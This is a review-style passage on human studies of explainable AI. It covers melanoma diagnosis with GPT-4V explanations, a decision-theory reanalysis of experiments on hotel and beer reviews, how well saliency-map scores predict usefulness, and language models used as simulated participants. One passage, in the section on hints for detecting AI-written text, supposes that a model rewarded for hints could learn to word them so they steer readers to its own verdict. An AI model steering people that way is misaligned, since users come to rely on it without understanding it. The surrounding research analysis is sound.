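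Ratings of trust and satisfaction require no match at all, as the experiments with placebo explanations showed.

### Lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI that classified ten of them correctly.

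All four groups saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Three also saw an explanation, which was a heatmap, a set of similar images or a text by the language model GPT-4V. GPT-4V wrote reasons to support a diagnosis that a separate model had made.

| Change in lay people's accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
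| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right, raising accuracy by 4.8 points compared with the prediction alone, and did the most harm when it was wrong, lowering accuracy by 6.5 points. They still raised accuracy overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would raise accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time.

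Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and an unnecessary appointment, although the missed melanoma is far worse. Most of the overall improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles.

The texts rarely mentioned signs that were not in the image, and more often applied medical criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a plausible reason to suspect cancer, but a lay reader would not know how often harmless moles are asymmetric. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor also improved people's accuracy more than poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar images did. People were apparently responding to something other than the quality of the reasons.

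When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the relationship between people's confidence and their accuracy. Suppose two people each misjudge a melanoma as harmless after reading an AI's explanation. One is unsure and sees a doctor anyway, while the other is certain and does nothing. Their accuracy scores are the same, but the second person is in much more danger. Experimenters therefore need to measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and how sure they are when they don't.

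In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at images of 34 skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Accuracy improved most when physicians saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Xu and colleagues report that experienced physicians resisted the AI's errors when they read written explanations.

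In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Xu concludes that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The physicians' results only partly support this, because the prediction alone helped them more than the explanations did.

The two experiments are also poorly suited to showing that expertise protects people. Lay people chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong suggestions could lower their accuracy a lot. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so their accuracy could have fallen by only about 11.5 percentage points on average, even if the AI had misled them every time it was wrong. Xu and colleagues note that the two tasks are not directly comparable, and they gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to measure the effect of training more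 fairly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university statement on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, describes the effect of fluent explanations as fading sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

Other research suggests that some medical training is not enough to stop explanations from misleading people when the AI is wrong. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Truss and colleagues cite radiology research in which specialists diagnosed better with step-by-step explanations from a language model than with its standard output.

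Both lay people and physicians did worse when the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion before giving their own diagnosis. This supports asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion, but it contradicts Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student drop-out, in which people who answered first followed more of the AI's wrong predictions.

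## Two experiments re-analysed with decision theory

If an explanation raises accuracy by only two percentage points, the explanation may be poor, or people may already have been deciding about as well as anyone could. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell which. They use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to estimate how much a decision-maker could gain from the information in a case, and compare that with what people gained in an experiment. They applied the method to two influential experiments, one on fake hotel reviews and one on whether reviews of beer and books were positive.

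### The parts of a decision

Guo and colleagues describe a decision in terms of four things:

- **State:** the unknown fact that the decision depends on, such as whether a patient has a disease.
- **Action:** what the decision-maker chooses, such as whether to order a biopsy.
- **Utility:** a score for each combination of action and state.
- **Signal:** what the decision-maker sees before choosing, such as an X-ray, an AI's prediction and an explanation.

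In the paper's biopsy example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores ε, a fixed number between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient has the disease.

The method compares people with an ideal Bayesian agent. This is an imaginary decision-maker who knows how often each signal occurs with each state, works out the probability of each state from the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is

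R(signal) = average over all signals of the highest expected utility available after seeing that signal.

Nobody who sees only the same signals can do better on average. Without any signal, the agent knows only how common the disease is, so it treats every patient the same way. The score for that policy is the baseline.

### One hundred patients

Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease and ε is 0.5. A biopsy's expected score equals the probability of disease, so the ideal agent orders one when that probability exceeds 50%. If it knows nothing about individual patients, it orders none and scores 0.50. Ordering biopsies for everyone would score 0.40.

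Now suppose that X-rays look suspicious for 40 patients, of whom 32 have the disease, and clear for the other 60, of whom eight have it. The ideal agent orders biopsies for the 40 suspicious cases and scores

(32 × 1 + 8 × 0 + 60 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.62.

The most anyone could gain from the X-rays over the baseline is therefore 0.12. Guo and colleagues call this maximum gain the theoretic value of explanation. The invented numbers match their estimate of about 0.12, calculated from real chest X-rays and hospital records. The biopsy in their example is hypothetical, because the actual condition was a heart problem, which they identified from blood tests.

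Doctors capture some of this value without an explanation. Suppose they order biopsies for 30 of the suspicious cases, 24 of which have the disease, and for 15 of the clear ones, two of which have it. They score (26 + 55 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.535. An ideal agent who saw only the doctors' decisions could do no better than copy them, but one who also saw the X-rays would score 0.62. The difference, 0.085, is the human-complementary value, meaning the part that doctors do not already capture.

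Finally, an experimenter shows the doctors an explanation. They now order biopsies for 35 of the suspicious cases, including 28 with the disease, and for the same 15 clear cases as before. This raises their score to 0.55, and the measured increase is the explanation's behavioural value.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Most that anyone could gain from the X-rays | 0.62 − 0.50 | 0.12 |
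| Part that doctors do not already capture | 0.62 − 0.535 | 0.085 |
| Measured effect of the explanation | 0.55 − 0.535 | 0.015 |

The explanation produced about 18% of the possible improvement, so a better one might help a lot. If the doctors had already scored 0.61 without it, the same small effect would have been more than anyone could expect, and the researchers would have done better to study another task.

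The measured effect can be negative, because an explanation can make decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretic value. For example, doctors who ordered biopsies for everyone would score 0.40, below the baseline, so an explanation that raised their score to 0.62 would add 0.22.

An earlier version of the paper gives an example with house prices in Ames, Iowa. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and exterior material reduced the ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the agent already had a simulated person's estimate of the price, the same facts reduced its error by only 9 points. The researchers generated these estimates with a simple formula, so the example illustrates the calculation but is not evidence about real buyers.

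### Why the ideal agent needs no explanation

Most explanations of single predictions are calculations from the input and the AI's output. An ideal agent who has both could do the same calculation itself, so any decision it could make with the explanation it could also make without it. The explanation can't lower its score either, because the agent can ignore it. Therefore

R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction).

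Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot add information to it. By the same reasoning, the AI's prediction adds nothing if the agent has everything the model used, so R(input, prediction) = R(input).

The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. To compare explanations, researchers can calculate how well the ideal agent would do if it saw only the explanation. With the chest X-rays, similar cases scored higher on this measure than LIME or SHAP attributions, but all of them scored much lower than the full information about the patient. Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match how much each explanation helps people.

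Explanations may still be useful despite this result, but anyone who expects one to help is assuming something about how people fall short of the ideal. For example, a doctor may read an X-ray imprecisely, and highlighting could make the relevant information easier to extract. Another doctor may understand the X-ray but make mistakes when she weighs up the information. She could check whether the AI relied on the features she considers important, and use this to decide how far to follow it.

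Someone who knows nothing about the disease or the AI has no basis for judging such an explanation. The explanation would help that person only if it gave direct information about the answer, such as how likely the AI is to be right.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, the task that Schemmer and colleagues later used. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers wrote the fakes. A simple word-based classifier classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. For each condition, Lai and Tan recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

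| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's label | 61.9% |
| AI's label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| AI's label and a heatmap of the ten most influential words | 72.5% |
| AI's label and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Heatmaps and similar reviews helped considerably when people also saw the AI's label. Without the label, they helped only slightly.

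Lai and Tan also tried a placebo heatmap that highlighted random words. People followed the AI's label 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, and both rates were significantly higher than the rate with the label alone. These rates measure reliance, though Lai and Tan call it trust.

Most of the accuracy that people reached with the real heatmap can be explained by how often they followed the AI. If they had followed 78.7% of its labels at random, they would have been right

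0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%

of the time, just below the 72.5% they achieved. They were not very selective about which labels to follow. Other participants saw a false statement that the AI was only 50% accurate, and even they followed it more than people who saw no statement about accuracy. This effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times."

### Beer, books and law school questions

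In Lai and Tan's experiment, someone who copied every label the AI gave would have beaten every group. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same problem throughout the earlier research they reviewed, where explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy but the AI would have done better alone. They argued that researchers should look for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

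This requires the person and the AI to make different mistakes, because working together gains nothing if their mistakes are exactly the same. If each is right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 1 − 0.16² = 97.4% of cases, and someone who always knew which one to believe could reach that figure.

Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The tasks were to classify 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer 20 LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every answer whether they were right. In the two review tasks, they earned an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

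The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations:

- Some explanations supported only the AI's answer.
- Others also showed the evidence for the second most likely answer.
- An adaptive version showed the evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low.

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases, selected by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT questions, they were short written arguments.

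On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People shown the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those shown highlights supporting its answer were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no explanation significantly improved accuracy compared with showing the AI's confidence.

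On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The LSAT explanations may have been especially misleading, because when the AI was wrong, participants read an argument written to support its answer. A researcher had written these arguments because the study guide used for the other explanations covered only the correct answers. Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations for their own LSAT experiment from this study.

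Compared with people working alone, people helped by the AI were 2.2% more accurate on the book reviews and 20.1% more accurate on the LSAT questions. The gain on the reviews was apparently smaller because the AI tended to make the same mistakes as people did. The reviews also differed in that explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

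People again rated the AI's help more highly when it came with explanations, though the explanations brought no measurable benefit. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw adaptive explanations made by the researcher called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On the LSAT questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. Bansal and colleagues had not planned these comparisons and did not test them for statistical significance.

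### What the re-analysis found

Guo and colleagues gave a right answer a utility of 1 and a wrong answer 0, so a gain in utility equals a gain in accuracy. In the hotel experiment, real heatmaps added 0.10 to accuracy, similar reviews added 0.08 and random heatmaps added 0.07. In the experiment with beer and book reviews, explanations had near-zero or slightly negative effects.

Guo and colleagues also found that the second experiment had left little room for improvement. In the original results, people who saw the AI's confidence already classified 89% of the beer reviews correctly, so even perfect decisions would have added only 11 percentage points. In the hotel experiment, people who saw the AI's label were right 61.9% of the time and could have reached 87% by copying it, so they had at least 25 points to gain. Highlighted words did not help with beer reviews, but this is weak evidence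 that they would fail on a task with more room for improvement.

The success with hotel reviews is also less impressive than it looks, because random heatmaps, used as placebos, produced about 70% of the real heatmaps' gain. Only the remaining 0.03 can be credited to the words the real heatmaps highlighted. Telling people how accurate the AI was worked at least as well as any explanation. The behavioural value measures whether people's decisions improved, but not whether they understood anything.

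The two experiments may have differed for a simpler reason. The AI was far better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy. On the beer reviews, it was about as good as people, so following it more often helped in some cases and hurt in others. This account predicts the same pattern as the one based on available gains, and two experiments are too few to distinguish them.

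A large gain from an explanation also doesn't mean that people and AI work well together. Explanations helped most in the hotel experiment, where every group did worse than the AI alone. If only accuracy mattered, a website would have done better to let the AI decide without people.

The estimates of what participants could achieve also have a technical weakness. Every review is different, so an ideal agent that had seen each one with its answer could memorise the answers and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews into clusters and testing the agent on reviews it has not seen. However, participants read the full reviews and could have noticed details that the clusters leave out, so they could have exceeded the estimated limit. Guo and colleagues recommend giving participants the same simplified information as the agent, which is impossible in an experiment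 that has already taken place.

They also applied the method to a simulated audit of a language model's training data. The state was whether the model had learned from toxic or non-toxic comments, and the explanation described patterns in its internal activity. Another language model played the human auditor, so the demonstration can't show whether such explanations help people. The auditor's instructions also described it as a security analyst when it saw explanations but not otherwise, which could have affected its answers.

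### Whether people have to be able to check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on the beer-review experiment, offer a different reason why explanations so often fail. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer.

Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI says that a path to the exit exists, a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check it in seconds. The person can then accept the AI's correct paths and spend time only on the mazes where its path fails, which could produce complementary performance even with an AI that is less accurate than the person. Similarly, a person can quickly check an AI's answer about Einstein's birthplace if the AI provides a passage from a trusted source that states it.

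The question also affects what a person can check. If an AI says which of three exits is nearest and draws only the path to that exit, the person still has to find the other two paths. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would fail but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would succeed.

A reader can't tell from the highlighted words alone whether a beer review is positive, because the words that matter may be elsewhere. An explanation can still reveal a serious error, for example if an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, since an AI often gives a wrong answer for a plausible reason. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and someone who rejects the reason may then wrongly reject the answer.

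Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help people without directly revealing the answer if it connects with something they already know. For example, the visible formula in the apartment experiments could have helped someone who knew the market, although people who saw it corrected the model's worst mistake less than those who did not.

The two positions are compatible. Guo and colleagues show that such explanations can help in principle, while Fok and Weld claim that they seldom do in practice. Fok and Weld support their claim with a list of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five of these tasks, and report complementary performance in all five, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they found no clear case in which explanations produced complementary performance. Three of those 24 tasks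 did show it, but they also showed it without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They count a trivia experiment among their five successes, but Bansal and colleagues had listed it as a study without complementary performance, noting that it did not report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used. The LSAT questions are also hard to classify. Fok and Weld list the written arguments in the earlier LSAT experiment as not allowing verification, but Cohen and colleagues' students outperformed the AI when they were given arguments from a language model, which they could check against the question.

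Verification is a matter of degree, as Fok and Weld acknowledge, so when an explanation improves decisions, a researcher can too easily conclude afterwards that it must have let people verify the answer. A fairer test would measure how quickly and reliably people can check an answer with each explanation, then use those measurements to predict which explanations will improve decisions in a separate experiment.

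### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Fok and Weld agree with decision theorists that reliance should be judged by what was known at the time. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the AI recommends refusing both, but only one would have repaid. Under the usual definition, the loan officer was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the two cases when the decisions were made.

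They prefer to ask whether the person followed the AI when, given what was known, it could be expected to do better than the person. They call this strategy-graded reliance and the usual definition outcome-graded. The ideal agent similarly chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In the example with 100 patients, it orders biopsies for eight healthy people and misses eight who are ill, even though nobody could do better with the same X-rays.

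Rates of over-reliance based on outcomes are still useful for comparing groups that judge the same cases, since both groups face the same luck. But a rate of zero may be impossible, and a researcher who counts it as a failure whenever people follow a wrong recommendation will expect too much of the explanation.

### Designing explanations around the decision

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) also used decision theory to build explanations. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, they adapted SHAP to show how each feature affects what the prediction adds to people's own judgements, which should draw attention to what people tend to miss.

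In an online experiment, people who saw both this version and ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more, relative to people without AI, than people who saw only ordinary SHAP or no explanation. This is evidence against a strict reading of Fok and Weld's argument, because neither version of SHAP lets a person confirm the answer. However, Fok and Weld are mainly interested in explanations that help people outperform the AI, not only people working without it.

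In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write hints to help people recognise AI-written text. The hints told readers what features to look for but did not give a verdict. With hints from standard language models, 2,452 volunteers had been right only 51.3% of the time. Shu and colleagues used these volunteers' decisions to predict how people would respond to new hints, and rewarded the model for hints that would probably lead to the right answer. In a new randomised experiment, people who saw the resulting hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, over 8 percentage points more than with hints from models trained in other ways.

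The comparison with the other training methods is stronger evidence than the rise from 51.3%, which came from a separate round of data collection. Even so, it is unclear what people learned from the successful hints. Language models were already good at detecting AI text on their own. A model trained this way could learn to word its hints to suggest its own verdict, and readers who followed them would become more accurate without getting better at judging the text.

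### Where the method is hard to apply

Researchers need cases with a known true answer to calculate any of these values. Lai and Tan knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had written those to order. For entries to the MIT Solve competition, there was only the judging panel's opinion. Guo, Ustun and Hullman acknowledge that past data may not be a good guide to some decisions, such as whether to invest in an unusual start-up. Even when a true answer exists, it may not be recorded. A hospital may never learn whether a patient who did not have a biopsy was ill, and a bank cannot see whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

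People also have to agree on the utility. In the biopsy example, an ε of 0.5 means that missing a disease is as bad as ordering a needless biopsy, because each scores 0.5 less than the better choice. Many doctors would disagree. If ε were 0.1, missing a disease would be nine times as bad, and the ideal agent would order biopsies even for patients with clear X-rays, 13% of whom have the disease. If ε were 0.9, it would order none, because even a suspicious X-ray means only an 80% chance of disease. In both cases the X-rays would be just as informative about the disease, but they would be worth nothing because they would never change the decision.

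The fraud researchers dealt with this by estimating costs in dollars. When nobody can agree on the costs, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the analysis with many different utilities. If one source of information is at least as valuable as another under every utility tested, the disagreement doesn't affect which source to choose. If the ranking changes, someone still has to decide which errors matter more.

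Another problem is that people may know things that are missing from the data. A doctor who has examined the patient may know about symptoms that appear in neither the X-ray nor the records, so she could score above 0.62. Researchers can partly allow for this by including people's own decisions among the signals. If the ideal agent does better with the doctors' decisions and the X-rays than with the X-rays alone, the doctors must know something that isn't in the X-rays. But this detects only knowledge that affects what people decide. If a doctor has noticed a symptom but sees its importance only after reading an explanation, researchers can't detect that knowledge from her earlier decisions.

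An estimate of the available gain also doesn't show that people can achieve it. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, notes that its method measures how much an ideal decision-maker could improve. If people fall far short of that ideal, they might need a better explanation, or the task might require calculations that no explanation could make easy.

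Finally, people want explanations for more than making better decisions. Fok and Weld mention finding faults in a model, checking that it complies with regulations, and the "right to explanation" associated with European data protection law. The method can cover some of these. A refused loan applicant, for example, has to decide whether to appeal without knowing whether the bank made a mistake, and researchers could measure whether an explanation leads applicants to appeal in the right cases. But if an applicant would accept the refusal with or without the bank's reasons, giving her the reasons would have a measured value of zero, even if she had a legal right to them.

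## Replacing human tests with computed scores or simulated participants

Tests on people are slow and expensive, and small ones are often inconclusive. Many researchers therefore compute a score for each explanation instead. More recently, some have had language models answer in place of human participants. Either method is useful only if it predicts what people would have done.

### Computed scores and the best heatmap

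Correctness, one of the most common computed scores, estimates how faithful an explanation is to the model. For an image classifier, researchers can delete the pixels that the explanation highlights, starting with the most important, and measure how far the model's confidence falls. They can also restore those pixels in a blurred copy of the image and measure how far the confidence rises. Other scores measure how concise a heatmap is, or how much it changes when the image changes slightly.

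*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared seven computed scores with tests on 166 graduates in information technology. Each participant saw heatmaps from one of three methods. In two proxy tasks, they estimated how often the classifier was right for 12 categories of image and predicted which of six images it would classify correctly. They also rated their trust, and rated their satisfaction on the scale from the DARPA programme.

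| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier (out of 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed scores on which the method came first | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The ratings showed no significant differences. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than both other methods, while Guided Backpropagation did best on the computed scores. But those scores were inconsistent, since Guided Backpropagation came first when the researchers deleted pixels and last when they added them back.

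Kares and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps with better scores led to better estimates. Of 21 comparisons, 12 were statistically significant, but in seven of those, better scores went with worse estimates. This happened, for example, when LIME heatmaps were scored by adding pixels back. I would not read much into any single result, because each comparison covers only 12 categories and the analysis did not account for some categories being harder to judge than others.

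### Does understanding rise with correctness?

The three methods also produce heatmaps that look different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of correctness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* kept the appearance the same and varied only correctness.

The researchers created wavy lines of 200 points and added to each a peak or a valley 30 points wide, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A simulated AI put lines with an added peak in class A and lines with an added valley in class B. A heatmap highlighted part of the line, supposedly the part the AI had used. Participants had to look at the shape under the highlighting, because where the highlighting fell gave no clue to the class.

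In the fully correct version, the highlighting was centred on the real feature. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the feature by 85%, 70% or 55%. They randomly assigned 200 people with university degrees to the four versions. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback. This prediction task is a form of forward simulation. Guessing would score 50%.

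| Correctness | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| Participants who could describe the real pattern | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

Understanding did not rise steadily with correctness. Increasing correctness from 55% to 70% brought no detectable gain, and the researchers could rule out a gain of 10 percentage points or more. Increasing it from 70% to 85% raised accuracy by a significant 8.1 points. The result for the increase from 85% to 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 14.8.

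The researchers suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which an explanation is of little use. But people who saw the 70% version scored close to chance, so their scores could not fall much further. A steady decline that reached chance at about 70% would produce much the same results. On an easier task, people might have coped with less accurate highlighting.

Either way, a developer could raise a method's correctness score, for example from 55% to 70%, without making its explanations more useful to users. At 70%, the highlighting still covered about 21 of the feature's 30 points, yet nobody in that group predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly. Nobody knows where existing methods fall on this scale, because researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a real model.

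Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, and many of the others were near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern, so predicting an AI's answers and knowing its rule are partly separate abilities. Ratings were a poor substitute for either test. In the 70% group, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. Ratings were related to accuracy mainly when the explanations were fully correct.

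Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the shifted heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. The simulated AI was also always right. With a real AI, a correct explanation may describe a bad reason, which the user then has to recognise as bad.

### Language models as participants

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a published study of explanations, using language models as the participants. The two best models matched six of the original study's nine statistical outcomes. All the models did best on questions about what the AI would predict and worst on questions about confidence.

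*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) extended the idea to five published studies and 14 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. A prompt told the model to pretend to be a participant and gave it the instructions, a case and usually an explanation, with feature attributions written out as numbers. The researchers averaged many answers for each type of explanation and compared the averages with the published human results.

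| Purpose of the explanation | Task | What the researchers compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learn a rule from examples | Accuracy with counterfactual, causal or no explanations | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Judge whether someone has a high income | Accuracy with similar examples, feature attribution or no AI | 0.67 |
| Engagement | Decide whether to see a recommended film | Stated likelihood with five explanations or none | 0.76 |
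| Model improvement | Choose training data for a diabetes classifier | Gain in accuracy with three sets of information | 0.57 |
| Advice after a refusal | Consider changes that would get a loan approved | Willingness to make small and large changes | 0.51 |

The agreement figures are Spearman rank correlations, which run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Without ties, the formula is

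ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of conditions. With three conditions, swapping first and second place gives a sum of 2 and a correlation of 0.5. Three of the five tests had only three conditions. A model that ordered them at random would score 0.5 or better half the time and match the human order exactly one time in six.

The order of the explanation types in the human results may be partly due to chance. In the original teaching study, people were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with none. Kenny and colleagues treated this order as fixed, so their margins of error don't include uncertainty in the human results. The loan figure instead shows that the models, like people in the original study, were less willing to make bigger changes, but the researchers did not compare the two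 sets of ratings plan by plan.

### Where the substitutes failed

The reliance test came from Chen and colleagues, whose participants judged people's incomes or professions with an AI's help. Kenny and colleagues adapted both tasks, but the language models could identify professions accurately from the biographies without advice. The AI adviser was right only about 63% of the time, so its advice was of little use to them. The researchers moved the profession task to an appendix and based their reliance result on the income task alone.

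That decision is reasonable, but the problem goes beyond one task. Reliance matters because people are unsure of their own answers and can't always tell when the AI is wrong. A language model that can solve the task without help isn't in that position, even if a prompt tells it to act like a person. As models improve, they will probably be able to solve more of these tasks unaided. Another limitation of the income test is that no group saw the AI's advice without an explanation.

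Model improvement was the other task with poor agreement. Only five of the 14 models had confidence intervals entirely above zero, and two Claude models scored −0.5. Each model had five attempts to choose better training data. Kenny and colleagues had an automated reviewer check 420 of the fourth attempts, and it found that 21% contradicted numbers in the prompt. Only 40 of the 420 attempts beat the previous best, 19 of them by classifying one more of the 116 test patients correctly. Attempts with reasoning errors succeeded about as often as those without, so the errors don't explain the poor agreement.

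### Why the right order is not enough

Simulated participants can get every score wrong and still rank explanations correctly. Kenny and colleagues compare them to two badly calibrated thermometers that can still show which of two rooms is warmer. The order is certain to survive if

|error for A − error for B| < |human score for A − human score for B|.

Suppose people decide 64% of cases correctly with explanation A and 58% with B, while simulated participants score 90% and 88%. The simulation overestimates accuracy by 26 points for A and 30 for B. It still ranks A first because these errors differ by 4 points, which is less than the 6-point gap between the human scores. If the simulated score for B were 91%, the errors would differ by 7 points and the simulation would rank B first.

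A substitute for human tests may rank explanations correctly but still get the size of the benefit wrong. In the first case, a real advantage of 6 points shrank to 2. The ranking is the same either way, but a company deciding whether an explanation is worth the extra reading time needs the correct figure. As *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) explains, an ordinary correlation would give a perfect score even if every simulated effect were ten times too large. The benchmark therefore scores agreement on whether an effect exists separately from agreement on its size. Across 12 classic studies and ten models, agreement with people was limited and inconsistent.

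A ranking also puts one option first when the options don't differ. This is a serious weakness because many experiments have found that explanations add nothing measurable to a recommendation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cui and colleagues replicated 156 experiments with simulated participants and reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, the simulated participants also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, so a team relying on them could easily conclude that a useless explanation works.

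The substitutes are most dependable when the differences between conditions are large. Across 26 pairs of conditions, Kenny and colleagues found that more models ordered a pair the way people did when the gap in the human results was wider (ρ = 0.54). *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) found the same tendency in published experiments on media effects. A modest study with real people would also be most likely to detect these large differences.

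### Published results in the training data

A language model may have been trained on the study it is supposed to reproduce. It could then repeat the published results without responding to the explanations as a new participant would, and its agreement with those results would overstate how well it could predict an unpublished study. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between people and language models, only one of which used scenarios new to the models.

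As a precaution, Kenny and colleagues replaced the well-known blood alcohol formula in the original teaching study with an invented rule and unnamed variables. They also asked GPT-4o to recall the average ratings from the film study, which dates from 2000, and its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (r = 0.21). But GPT-4o was one of 14 models, and a model that can't reproduce the ratings may still have learned which explanations people found persuasive. Of the five studies, the film study had the highest agreement with the human results.

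The researchers also argue that memorised answers to the test questions would raise accuracy equally in every condition, so the ranking of the conditions would stay the same. This holds only if the model still has room to improve, and it doesn't cover a model that has learned which condition won in the human study. A stronger test would have the models predict the results of a human study before it is published.

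### Uses in early design

Simulated participants are better suited to early rounds of design, which need quick feedback more than precise estimates. They can expose confusing instructions or a task that is too easy, and help a team decide which of many candidates to try on people first. In *UXAgent* (2025), five researchers examined data from 60 simulated users of a shopping website. They found the behaviour "not like real humans" but still useful for improving the design of a study.

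Kenny and colleagues recommend including a condition without an explanation, trying several families of models, and starting with about 100 responses. With that many responses, a model's ranking matched its own full-sample ranking on 93.4% of pairs. More responses make the ranking more stable, but they can't correct a model that consistently differs from people.

Correcting such a model requires human data. In one method that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers test some real people, have the model predict those people's answers, and then have it predict answers for a much larger sample from the same population:

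corrected average = human average + λ × (simulated average for the large sample − simulated average for the people tested)

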